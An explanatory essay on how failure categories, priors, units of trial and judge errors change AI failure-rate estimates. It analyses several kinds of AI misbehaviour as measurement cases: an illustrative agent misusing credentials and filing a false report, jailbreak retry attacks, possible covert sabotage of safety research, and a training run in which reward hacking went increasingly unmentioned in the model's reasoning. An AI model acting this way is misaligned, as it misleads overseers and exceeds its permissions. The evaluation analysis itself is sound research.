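# How AI failure-rate estimates depend on the way failures are categorised

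## What a failure rate is and where categories enter it

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that it fails in a single use, under stated conditions. Developers, auditors and government institutes estimate this rate by running the system on test tasks, checking what it did, and counting the bad results. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main evidence.

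A failure rate depends on the system, the tests and, less obviously, the categories used to sort the results. Two analysts can start from the same test record and report different probabilities because one has a single heading for misuse of access and the other has five. This change in an estimate when the same possibilities are divided differently is called partition dependence. The difference is legitimate when the analysts are answering different questions. Sometimes, though, they are answering the same question, and their estimates differ only because one list is longer.

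### Trials, failures and failure modes

A trial is one counted opportunity to fail, such as a prompt, a complete run, a single step or an hour of use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a trial as a task, meaning a series of related prompts with one goal, begun in a fresh session. The usual formulas assume that trials are independent and share the same chance of failure, but prompts within a conversation depend on one another. An agent that carries memory from one task to the next also breaks that assumption.

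Failure is harder to define. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international engineering vocabulary in which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. Khlaaf warns that standards and industries use the word inconsistently. A general-purpose language model adds a further difficulty because it comes with no specification to violate. Someone has to write one, and a judge, which may be a person, program or model, has to apply it to decide whether a given output is a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore treat reliability as dependent on the chosen failure definition and scoring process, not just on the model. A failure mode is a named kind of failure, such as unauthorised access or a false report.

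Khlaaf also objects to assigning failure probabilities to software at all. Hardware parts fail at random, through wear or radiation, so engineers can measure a rate, but software fails systematically, because the same design flaw produces the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. Reliability engineers reply, in part, that the randomness can come from how the software is used. If tasks arrive according to some distribution, there is a definite probability that the next one will trigger a flaw. A failure rate therefore means very little unless that distribution is stated.

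### An agent and 500 runs

Suppose a company tests a software agent on 500 runs, each starting from a fresh session. In 490 runs, nothing goes wrong. In six, the agent attempts something forbidden and a safeguard blocks it. In the remaining four, the agent completes a violation, using credentials nobody had given it in three runs and filing a false report about its work in one. The testers also check whether the agent deletes data and find no cases. A variant of the agent then attempts the same 500 tasks with no failures.

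A partition divides all possible outcomes into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The simplest partition here has two categories, "completed violation" and "everything else". Another has four: unauthorised credentials, false report, data deletion, and everything else. The four-way partition is a refinement of the two-way one because it splits "completed violation" into three categories and leaves "everything else" unchanged. Merging those three categories back into one is called coarsening.

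Dividing outcomes into finer categories does not change the observed frequency. With two categories, the agent's rate of completed violations is 4/500, or 0.8%. With four, it is 3/500 + 1/500 + 0/500, which is also 0.8%. The total would stay the same if an analyst split the credential cases into passwords, access keys and session tokens, or added forty failure modes that nobody saw, because each unseen mode would add zero. This holds as long as each failed run sits in exactly one category, so a run with both a stolen password and a false report must not count twice.

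### Three routes into the estimate

Analysts sometimes disagree about what to count, and they sometimes do more than count and divide. As a result, the choice of categories can affect a failure-rate estimate in three ways.

Which runs count as failures depends on how the category is defined. If "failure" includes blocked attempts, the same record gives the agent ten failures and a rate of 2.0%, two and a half times the earlier figure. Which figure is right depends on whether the question is about damage done or about what the agent tries to do. The rate also depends on who judges the runs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models for the UK AI Security Institute to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. An automated judge flagged a small share of runs. Human reviewers read a subset of the flagged runs and found only false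 positives, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The testing tool could also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one run could have several branches. The team therefore kept separate figures for the last branch, any branch, and the average across branches.

Categories also affect the prior, which is the set of probabilities an analyst holds before using the test data. Updating the prior with that data gives the posterior. Analysts often express a prior in pseudo-counts, which are imaginary observations added to the real ones. If every named failure mode gets its own pseudo-count, a longer list of modes makes failure look more likely before the first run.

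Categories enter by a third route when analysts weight and bound results. Suppose that 100 of the 500 runs involved server administration and 400 involved office work, and that three of the four violations occurred on servers. The violation rate is then 3% for server administration and 0.25% for office work. A customer who uses the agent equally for both faces a rate of about 1.6%, double the test average of 0.8%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build such weights into their method through an operational profile, a probability distribution over the tasks that users bring. The weights make the estimate more realistic, but someone has to choose the task categories they apply to.

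Upper bounds on the failure rate also depend on the categories. For the clean variant, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which 500 runs would all be clean one time in twenty. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. An analyst who computes this bound separately for credentials, false reports and deletion, and then adds the three, gets 1.8% from the same runs. The grouping of runs has a comparable effect. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes an agent evaluation in which one rule applied in all 456 runs and the agent never broke it. If the runs are independent trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66%. But the runs came from only 114 tasks, and repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results. If the tasks are the independent units instead, the bound is about 2.6%, and the paper rightly treats the 0.66% figure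 as optimistic.

### Why an observed zero is not a rate of zero

The variant's observed frequency is 0/500, but it may still be capable of failing. A system that fails once in 500 runs on average has a 37% chance of getting through 500 independent runs without failing, since 0.998^500 ≈ 0.37. For a system that fails once in 1,000, the chance is 61%.

Kaur measures how little such a result reveals about rare harms. Suppose a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful output, and we want to know whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, which is a small update. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result divides those odds by nearly fourteen, so it is much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones.

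The usual error bar doesn't help either. The standard error of a proportion is √(f(1−f)/n), where f is the observed frequency and n the number of trials, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For the agent with four failures, this gives roughly 0.02% to 1.58%. For its three credential failures alone, the interval starts at −0.08%, which is impossible for a failure rate. For the clean variant, f is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, call this outcome "clearly not right". Their simulations show that the problem is not limited to this extreme case, since with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

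Better intervals exist, and some, such as the 0.6% bound above, need no prior. But a bound gives only an upper limit, and someone deciding whether to deploy the variant often wants a single probability that the next run will fail. To get one from a record with no failures, an analyst has to add something to the data, and a prior is an explicit way to do so.

A prior can correct only some problems with a failure-rate estimate. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping notice, or might wait for a trigger that the tests did not contain. If so, the test runs and the dangerous situations are different kinds of trial, and a failure rate calculated from the test runs does not apply to the dangerous situations.

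### The rule of succession

The oldest formula for estimating a failure rate is the rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s events in n trials, the rule puts the probability of the event on the next trial at (s+1)/(n+2). Laplace stated it in words in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), for an event that has happened every time so far.

The derivation is short. Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails, and let the prior be uniform, so that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. For a given p, a particular sequence with s failures in n independent runs has probability p^s(1−p)^(n−s). By Bayes' rule the posterior density of p is proportional to that expression. The probability that the next run fails is the average of p under the posterior:

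∫ p^(s+1)(1−p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s(1−p)^(n−s) dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

A standard result is that ∫ p^a(1−p)^b dp = a!b!/(a+b+1)! for whole numbers a and b. The numerator is therefore (s+1)!(n−s)!/(n+2)! and the denominator is s!(n−s)!/(n+1)!. Their ratio is (s+1)/(n+2).

Neyman (2020), in *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule of succession*, reaches the same answer without integrals. Suppose n+2 points are scattered at random on a circle, and two of them are picked at random as markers. The arc running clockwise from the first marker to the second is the failure zone, and its share of the circle is uniformly random, like p. The other n points are the runs. If s of them land in the failure zone, they cut it into s+1 arcs, out of n+2 on the whole circle. A new point is equally likely to land on any arc, so it falls in the failure zone with probability (s+1)/(n+2). The two markers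 behave like one extra failure and one extra clean run, which are the rule's two pseudo-counts.

The rule gives a failure rate of 5/502, or 1.0%, for the agent with four completed violations, slightly above the observed 0.8%. It gives 1/502, or 0.2%, for the clean variant, which implies an even chance of at least one failure in the next 501 runs.

Whether 0.2% is sensible depends on the uniform prior, which is a stronger assumption than it looks because it puts the chance that the first run fails at one half. Laplace knew that outside knowledge could overturn the result. He calculated that 1,826,213 consecutive sunrises give odds of 1,826,214 to one on another tomorrow, but added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that many critics ignored this addition and dismissed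 the rule as absurd.

One way to use outside knowledge is to keep the total at two pseudo-counts but change how they are split between failures and clean runs. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) does this, taking the prior mean from public evaluation results. If those results suggested that comparable agents fail in 1% of runs, the prior would contribute 0.02 of a failure and 1.98 clean runs.

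A more drastic change is to allow that the system might never fail. The uniform prior gives that possibility probability zero, and no number of clean runs can raise it. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving it some of the prior probability, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) works out the consequences. With half the prior on "never fails" and the other half spread uniformly, the probability that the next run fails after n clean runs is 1/(n+2)², and the chance that the variant's next 501 runs are all clean rises from one half to 99.9%. A single failure rules out "never fails" and restores Laplace's formula.

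| Method | Four failures in 500 | No failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.80% | 0% |
| Rule of succession | 1.00% | 0.20% |
| Two pseudo-counts, prior mean 1% | 0.80% | 0.004% |
| Haldane's rule | 1.00% | 0.0004% |

The choice of prior hardly matters with four failures, but with none, the three estimates that use a prior differ by a factor of about 500, and we cannot tell from the data which is right. In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) objects that in priors of Haldane's type, the share of probability given to "never fails" is arbitrary and no observation supplies it. A share of one half would be hard to defend for a variant of an agent that has just misused credentials three times.

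## Deciding what counts as a failure

Every estimate for the agent so far, with or without a prior, has started from its four completed violations. Counting the six blocked attempts too would raise the rate from 0.8% to 2.0%. That gap comes from the definition of failure, so a bigger test would make each estimate more precise without closing it. With 500 runs, the standard errors of the two figures are about 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points. With 50,000 runs they would be about 0.04 and 0.06 points, but if the agent behaved as before, the estimates would still be 0.8% and 2.0%. Statisticians call the exact quantity that an estimate is meant to measure the estimand, and changing the definition of failure changes the estimand.

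There is also no ready-made definition of failure. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a working AI system and find all of them inadequate. The first is fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. The second is meeting the vendor's claims, but a vendor can choose a specification too weak to solve the problem. The third, meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system, is too broad because it mixes malfunction with wider ethical complaints. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask only that anyone who claims a system is reliable state the failure definition, the operating conditions and the evidence together.

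### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine the attack success rate, a popular measure in red teaming, where testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which the tester starts from a harmful request, called the base prompt, and rewords it, adds text to it or changes the system's settings until the system complies. The attack success rate is usually the share of base prompts on which the tester succeeded, not the share of individual attempts, and studies differ in how many tries each prompt gets.

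Chouldechova and colleagues treat this rate as an estimate of a probability of success, the estimand. To define that probability, a study has to specify which responses count as misbehaviour, how likely attackers are to pursue each harmful goal, and the conditions they work under, including their knowledge and resources. In practice, researchers use a judge in place of the definition of misbehaviour and a list of prompts in place of the attackers' goals.

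Two attack success rates can support a conclusion about which system is safer if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities they are meant to estimate (their estimands) are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

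A jailbreak's reported success rate depends partly on how many responses are generated for each prompt. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported 89% success for their method, which varies how a model samples its text, against 31% for an established rival that searches for a disruptive suffix. They scored one response per prompt for the rival, but for their own method they generated 392 responses per prompt, eight at each of 49 settings, and scored the most promising one. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

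Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the same 100 base prompts, from the MaliciousInstruct collection, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the retries. They drew 49 responses to every prompt at every setting, and added two settings with a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. For the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the chance that a single response succeeds (the one-shot rate) stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose with temperature.

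The one-shot rate can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate climbs, because of how success is spread across prompts. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. The one-shot rate is 0.20, and so is the best-of-49 rate. Now suppose the 20 succeed 92% of the time and the 80 succeed 2% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 0.20, but the best-of-49 rate is about 0.70, since each of the 80 now has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Higher temperatures had a similar effect in the experiment. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from almost no chance to a small one.

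The researchers also tried 160 prompts from a study by Chu and colleagues on the smaller, 7-billion-parameter chat model. They used no jailbreak, sampled 50 responses per prompt at high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

The best-of-many rate better describes the threat from an attacker who can use a script to retry many times, while the one-shot rate is closer to what an ordinary user experiences. Because the two rates measure different things, a difference between them is not evidence of improvement.

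### Attempts or completed harm

One argument for counting only the agent's completed violations is that these are the ones that affect the customer, and the safeguard is part of the product the customer buys. The argument for counting attempts comes from safety engineering, where, Khlaaf notes, engineers assess risk from hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, rather than from accidents. An agent that keeps trying to get other people's credentials is a hazard whether or not something stops it. Attempts are also more common than completed violations, so a test of a given size provides more data on them.

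The company should report both the attempt rate and the completed rate, because the completed rate depends on the safeguard. The agent made attempts in 2.0% of runs, and 40% of those attempts got past the safeguard, so the completed rate was 0.8%. A customer who runs the agent without the safeguard faces a rate closer to 2.0%, and one whose safeguard stops nine attempts in ten faces 0.2%. The 40% is based on only ten attempts, though, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the test is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works.

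Attempts are harder to define than completed violations. If an agent lists the contents of a forbidden folder and then leaves, one reviewer will call it an attempt and another will call it a mistake. Blocking an action may also end the run early, so reviewers can't see what the agent would have done next.

### The severity threshold

A low threshold for failure gives more events to count and earlier warning, but it can fill the count with trivial events, while a high threshold leaves only the very few events people fear. Khlaaf grades severity and likelihood separately, and in one worked example the likelihood class "occasional" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in ten. The agent's rates of 0.8% and 2.0% both fall in that class. If a decision rests on classes that broad, counting blocked attempts as failures may not change the likelihood class.

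In other cases the estimate depends almost entirely on the threshold. Chu and colleagues' prompts included ten on political activities, each meant to elicit a breach of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against the policy's wording. They judged that complying would clearly breach the policy for one prompt, might breach it for seven, and would not breach it for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so. The highest possible success rate is therefore 10% if only the clear breach counts, and 80% if the possible breaches count too. Chu and colleagues reported a rate above 80% for two OpenAI models, so they must have counted some answers that broke no rule, at least on Chouldechova and colleagues' reading of the policy.

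A company can report failure rates at several thresholds. If one of the agent's four completed violations exposed customer data, the company could report 2.0% for any attempt, 0.8% for any completed violation and 0.2% for exposed data, and let readers choose the threshold that matters to them.

### Refusals, crashes and unfinished runs

Some runs produce no answer, or only a refusal. A refusal counts in the system's favour in a jailbreak test but usually against it in a test of competence. Pan and colleagues would credit a system that notices a gap in its reasoning and abstains or hands the case to a person. They also count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. Crediting abstention is sensible where a wrong answer does damage, but a system that refuses every task would then have a failure rate of zero, so the refusal rate has to appear next to the failure rate.

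*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and its results show how much a failure rate can depend on what counts as a failure. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed four problems, but it had rejected two of them as impossible. Treating those two rejections as abstentions lowers the wrong-answer rate from 8% to 4%, though that would be generous, since both problems had solutions. With web access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also missed four problems. On one, it kept hitting its output limit and returned nothing valid. Dropping that run gives three errors in 49, or 6.1%, instead of 8%. The missing answer is a failure to a physicist who needs the calculation done, but not to one who wants to know how often to distrust an answer.

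Dropping invalid runs also assumes that they would have produced violations about as often as the others. Suppose 50 of the software agent's 490 uneventful runs had crashed. Excluding them raises the violation rate only slightly, to 4/450, or 0.89%. But long and complicated runs are more likely to crash and also give an agent more chances to misbehave. If every crash hid a violation, the rate would be 54/500, or 10.8%. That is an extreme case, but readers can calculate it only if the company reports how many runs crashed.

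### Errors by the judge

Even a clear rule needs a judge to apply it, and the judge's mistakes shift the measured rate in a predictable way. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They show by example that a comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Each system misbehaves half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. For the first system, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of clean outputs, which gives a measured failure rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of clean outputs, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

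Real judges disagree by more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put the success rate of one attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, so the two judges ranked the models in opposite order. Huang and colleagues' judge flagged some responses as harmful even though they contained only a marker for unknown or finished text, until the researchers filtered them out.

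When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If the agent's true rate of completed violations is 0.8%, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, the expected measured rate is 1.7%, and more than half of the flagged runs are clean. More testing brings the estimate closer to 1.7% rather than the true 0.8%. A method that gives the same estimate under every choice of categories would have the same error. In an extreme case, Souly and colleagues' reviewers found that all the flagged runs they read were false positives.

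The formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

This correction works only if the judge's error rates are well known. Suppose the measured rate is 1.7%, but the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere between about 0.2% and 1.4%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.25 percentage points would take about 6,000 clean runs with trustworthy labels, twelve times as many runs as in the agent's whole test.

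It takes much less work for people to read every flagged run, since there would be only eight or nine in 500. That removes the false alarms but doesn't catch violations that the judge missed, which also loosen any upper bound drawn from a clean test. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the runs that the judge passed.

### When the answer key is wrong

Human experts make labelling errors too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. The experts who had contributed those problems rechecked them and found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and after the corrections Astra's answer was right in every case. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50, so each relabelled answer moves the error rate by two percentage points, as much as the entire final error rate. The researchers also widened the answer key after the last runs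 for two problems whose wording had left a convention open. The one remaining failure is arguable, because the expected solution involves some play on the terms of the question, and no other agent solved it.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts sort apparent failures on six physics benchmarks into real mistakes by the model, right answers that the grader had rejected, and faulty questions or reference solutions. On the three benchmarks built from public sources, only four of 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were real mistakes. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal. The 152 cases are not a random sample, since the experts looked only at questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong.

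A change in grading can greatly alter a headline score. The published score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the CritPt benchmark was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% using their own reference solutions and evaluation procedure, without changing the wording of any question. Their figure covers only 56 of the 70 questions, but that cannot explain the gap, because the model would still have scored 66% if it had failed the other 14.

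Audits of this kind are biased if reviewers recheck only the failures. They can lower the failure rate but never raise it, because nobody rechecks the wrong answers that the grader accepted. This matters little in *TheoPhysEval*, where the answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to match by luck, but it matters more in safety tests, where the label is often just "violation" or "no violation". Removing faulty questions also changes what the score measures. On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the original score covers 202 questions and the corrected one covers 116.

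### A part that falls while the total rises

A developer can also unintentionally lower a failure rate by reducing only the failures that are easy to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), hacking-related words became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

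These figures have different denominators. The 61% is a relative fall in the use of certain words, and the 26% is a relative rise in certain features of the solutions. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of the hacks, not of all runs, so on their own they don't measure how often the model hacked. We can combine the figures by assuming there were 100 hacks at the start and that the solution features track the number of hacks.

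| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |

On these assumptions, openly discussed hacks fell by about 10%, not 61%. Both figures can be right if the model used fewer hacking words per hack. But a summary saying that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% confuses the two measures. It also doesn't fit the other figures, because with 36.4% of hacks unmentioned, a 61% fall in the mentioned ones would mean that total hacking had dropped by about 45%.

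An evaluator would report progress by counting only the shortcuts that the model discussed, but the opposite by counting all of them. A judge that relied on the written reasoning could catch at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end, so its measured rate could drop by 28% even if the model hacked just as often. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less often.

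Shares can also mislead, because a category's share can rise sharply when its count barely changes. In *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark, access to tools cut the models' calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75. Conceptual errors therefore rose from 36% to 53% of the two kinds combined.

### Signs that the definition has moved

A jump in the failure rate just after a change of rubric, the written instructions that a judge follows, is the clearest sign of a problem with the comparison. Suppose the agent had a failure rate of 0.8% last year under the old rubric, and its successor has a rate of 2.0% under a new one. If the old transcripts also give 2.0% under the new rubric, the change of rubric accounts for the whole rise. This check takes little effort, but the company must have kept the transcripts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments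 partly because other researchers' logs lacked the detail needed to recompute the rates.

A growing "other" category is harder to notice because the headline rate may not change. Suppose a second test of the agent again finds four violations under the named headings, but the number of runs that reviewers file under "other concerns" rises from two to twelve. If the failure count excludes "other concerns", the company will report a steady 0.8% even though reviewers have concerns about more runs. Some drift of this kind is normal in a young field. Raji and colleagues built their taxonomy of AI failures by tagging 283 cases and revising the tags as they went. But if a test team revises its headings this way, it has to relabel the earlier runs before comparing rates.

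Two reports can also use the same term for different events. Chu and colleagues count a "Top-1" success when at least one variant of a jailbreak works on a given prompt. Yu and colleagues, in their work on the GPTFuzzer jailbreak, use "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best variant across all prompts. If a jailbreak has two variants and each works on a different half of the prompts, its Top-1 success rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

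## Choosing the unit: prompts, runs, steps or hours

Even with an agreed definition of failure, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one opportunity to fail. Suppose each of the agent's 500 runs had ten steps and took half an hour. The four completed violations then come to 0.8% per run, 0.08% per step, or 1.6 per hundred hours. An evaluator can convert between these figures as long as the agent keeps working at the same pace. If an update makes the agent twice as fast but leaves its failures per run unchanged, its failures per hour double.

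The choice of unit becomes a bigger problem when an analyst adds a prior. A uniform prior on the failure rate per run is a different assumption from a uniform prior on the failure rate per step, and the two can lead to different forecasts from the same record.

### One quiet decade, several answers

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses an imaginary region to illustrate the problem. Seismologists there have recorded no earthquakes in ten years of monitoring, and local architects want to know the chance of another ten years without one.

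One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial. The rule of succession then gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, and so a 2/3 chance of quiet. A colleague treats each year as a trial. After ten quiet years, the chance that the eleventh is quiet is 11/12. If it is, the chance for the twelfth is 12/13, and so on up to 20/21. Almost everything cancels when these are multiplied:

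11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%.

Cutting the decade into N periods gives (N+1)/(2N+1), which tends to 1/2 as the periods get shorter.

The seismologists disagree because they started with different priors. Before any observation, a uniform prior on the decade gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. A uniform prior on the yearly rate gives a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11. The colleague who counted in years therefore started by assuming a 91% probability of an earthquake within the decade, probably without noticing.

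The choice of unit makes almost no difference when the record is long. For the clean variant of the agent, counting runs gave a 1/502 chance that the next run fails. Counting its 5,000 clean steps, and assuming every step has the same failure rate, gives a 10/5,011 chance that at least one of the next ten steps fails. Both round to 0.20%. The unit matters more when the test consists of a few very long runs. After three clean week-long runs, the chance that a fourth contains a failure is 20% if each week counts as one trial and 24% if each day does.

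### A prior that has no unit

Sevilla and Erdil address this problem by treating time as continuous instead of counting trials. They assume that events follow a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, so the number of events in a period of length T has mean λT. The analyst still needs a prior for λ, and it should not depend on whether λ is measured per day or per year.

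That requirement determines the prior. Let f(λ) be its density, and let λ = cμ, where μ is the same rate in a new unit and c is the conversion factor. Converting the old density to the new unit gives c·f(cμ). Applying the same rule directly in the new unit gives f(μ). The two agree for every c and μ only if f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ.

After S events in time T, the posterior density is proportional to λ^(S−1)e^(−Tλ). For a given λ, the chance of no event in a further time t is e^(−tλ). Averaging that over the posterior gives

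P(no event in t) = ∫ λ^(S−1)e^(−(T+t)λ) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(S−1)e^(−Tλ) dλ = (1+t/T)^(−S),

with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. Only the ratio t/T appears, so it makes no difference whether the analyst counts in hours, days or steps, provided that they convert at a fixed rate.

The formula breaks down when S = 0, the case that matters most for safety testing. It then gives a probability of 1 that no event will ever happen, however short the record, because the prior has infinite weight near λ = 0. One observed event rules out a rate of zero and removes this infinite weight, but a record with no events leaves it in place.

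Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one imaginary event, which they call a virtual success (for an AI test, it is a pseudo-count of failure). The chance of no event becomes (1+t/T)^(−1). They derive this both by letting the length of the trials in Laplace's rule shrink to zero and by using a restricted version of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. For the seismologists it gives 1/2, the limit of the series above. But the original formula gives the same answer for S = 1, so a record with one failure would look no worse than a clean one. They therefore recommend adding the imaginary event in every case, which gives (1+t/T)^(−(S+1)). If the analyst chose to start the record at the first event, that event isn't counted in S, because the record was bound to contain it.

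The repair removes the dependence on the unit, but the pseudo-count, a, is still a choice. Any prior proportional to λ^(a−1) gives (1+t/T)^(−(S+a)), where the unit cancels for every a. Sevilla and Erdil's original prior has a = 0 and their repaired rule has a = 1. For the clean variant, a = 1 gives a 0.20% chance that the next run fails, while a = 0.1 gives 0.02%.

In one of their examples, they forecast the chance that Chile would go 7.5 years without an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more, given two such earthquakes in the 12 years after one in 2010. The rule without an imaginary event gives 38%, and Laplace's rule applied month by month gives 24%. Adding the imaginary event to the first calculation lowers the result to (12/19.5)³, or 23%, so almost all of the gap comes from the imaginary event rather than from counting in months.

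Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait, because the imaginary event makes very low rates unlikely. It also fails when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. After ten hours of testing without a failure, it gives an agent a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in a year of continuous use, a figure that reflects the imaginary failure far more than the ten hours. The rule also ignores background knowledge, which they agree an analyst should use when there is any.

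### Starting from outside evidence

The other remedy puts that background knowledge into the prior. In a 2021 report, the researcher Tom Davidson used such a prior, which he called semi-informative, to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method. Laplace's rule would have given the researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability taken from comparable cases, such as earlier ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures.

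The analyst also chooses a number of virtual successes, v, which controls how quickly the estimate falls as the event keeps not happening. If p is the first-trial probability, the chance of the event on the next trial, after n trials without it, is

v ÷ (v/p + n).

With p = 1/2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule for a record with no failures. With p = 1/100, a hundred trials without a failure lower the estimate to 1/200 if v = 1, but only to 1/110 if v = 10.

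For the clean variant, suppose experience with similar agents suggests a 1% chance of failure on the first run. After 500 clean runs, the chance that the next one fails is 0.17% with v = 1 and 0.67% with v = 10. The earlier prior, with two pseudo-counts and a mean of 1%, corresponds to v = 0.02, which is why it gave only 0.004%. People who agree on the chance of failure on the first run can still disagree widely about v.

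This approach adjusts the first-trial probability when the unit changes. If a run has an initial 1% chance of failing, each of its ten steps gets about 0.1%, and the forecast for the next run stays at 0.17%. Sevilla and Erdil consider the method solid when good comparison cases exist, but they prefer their own rule for quick estimates because it needs fewer judgements.

But some changes of unit also change the assumption about what drives the outcome. Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 using three kinds of trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, and a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system. The central estimates were 4%, 8% and 15% respectively. Calendar years pass at a steady pace, while research effort and computing power had been growing quickly. Davidson gave each kind of trial a third of the weight. A company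 faces a similar choice when it decides whether an agent's risk grows with hours, steps or the number of systems it can reach, and it has to make that choice whichever prior it uses.

### Ten steps in a run

So far, all the steps in a run have shared one failure rate. An analyst might reasonably object that reading a request and logging in to a server are different jobs with different risks, and give each of the ten steps its own rate with its own uniform prior. The clean variant has passed each step 500 times, so the chance of passing it next time is 501/502. If the ten rates are independent, the chance that the next run fails somewhere is

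1 − (501/502)^10 = 2.0%.

That is ten times the figure from a uniform prior on the whole run, although the variant has never failed. With a hundred steps, the same calculation gives 18%.

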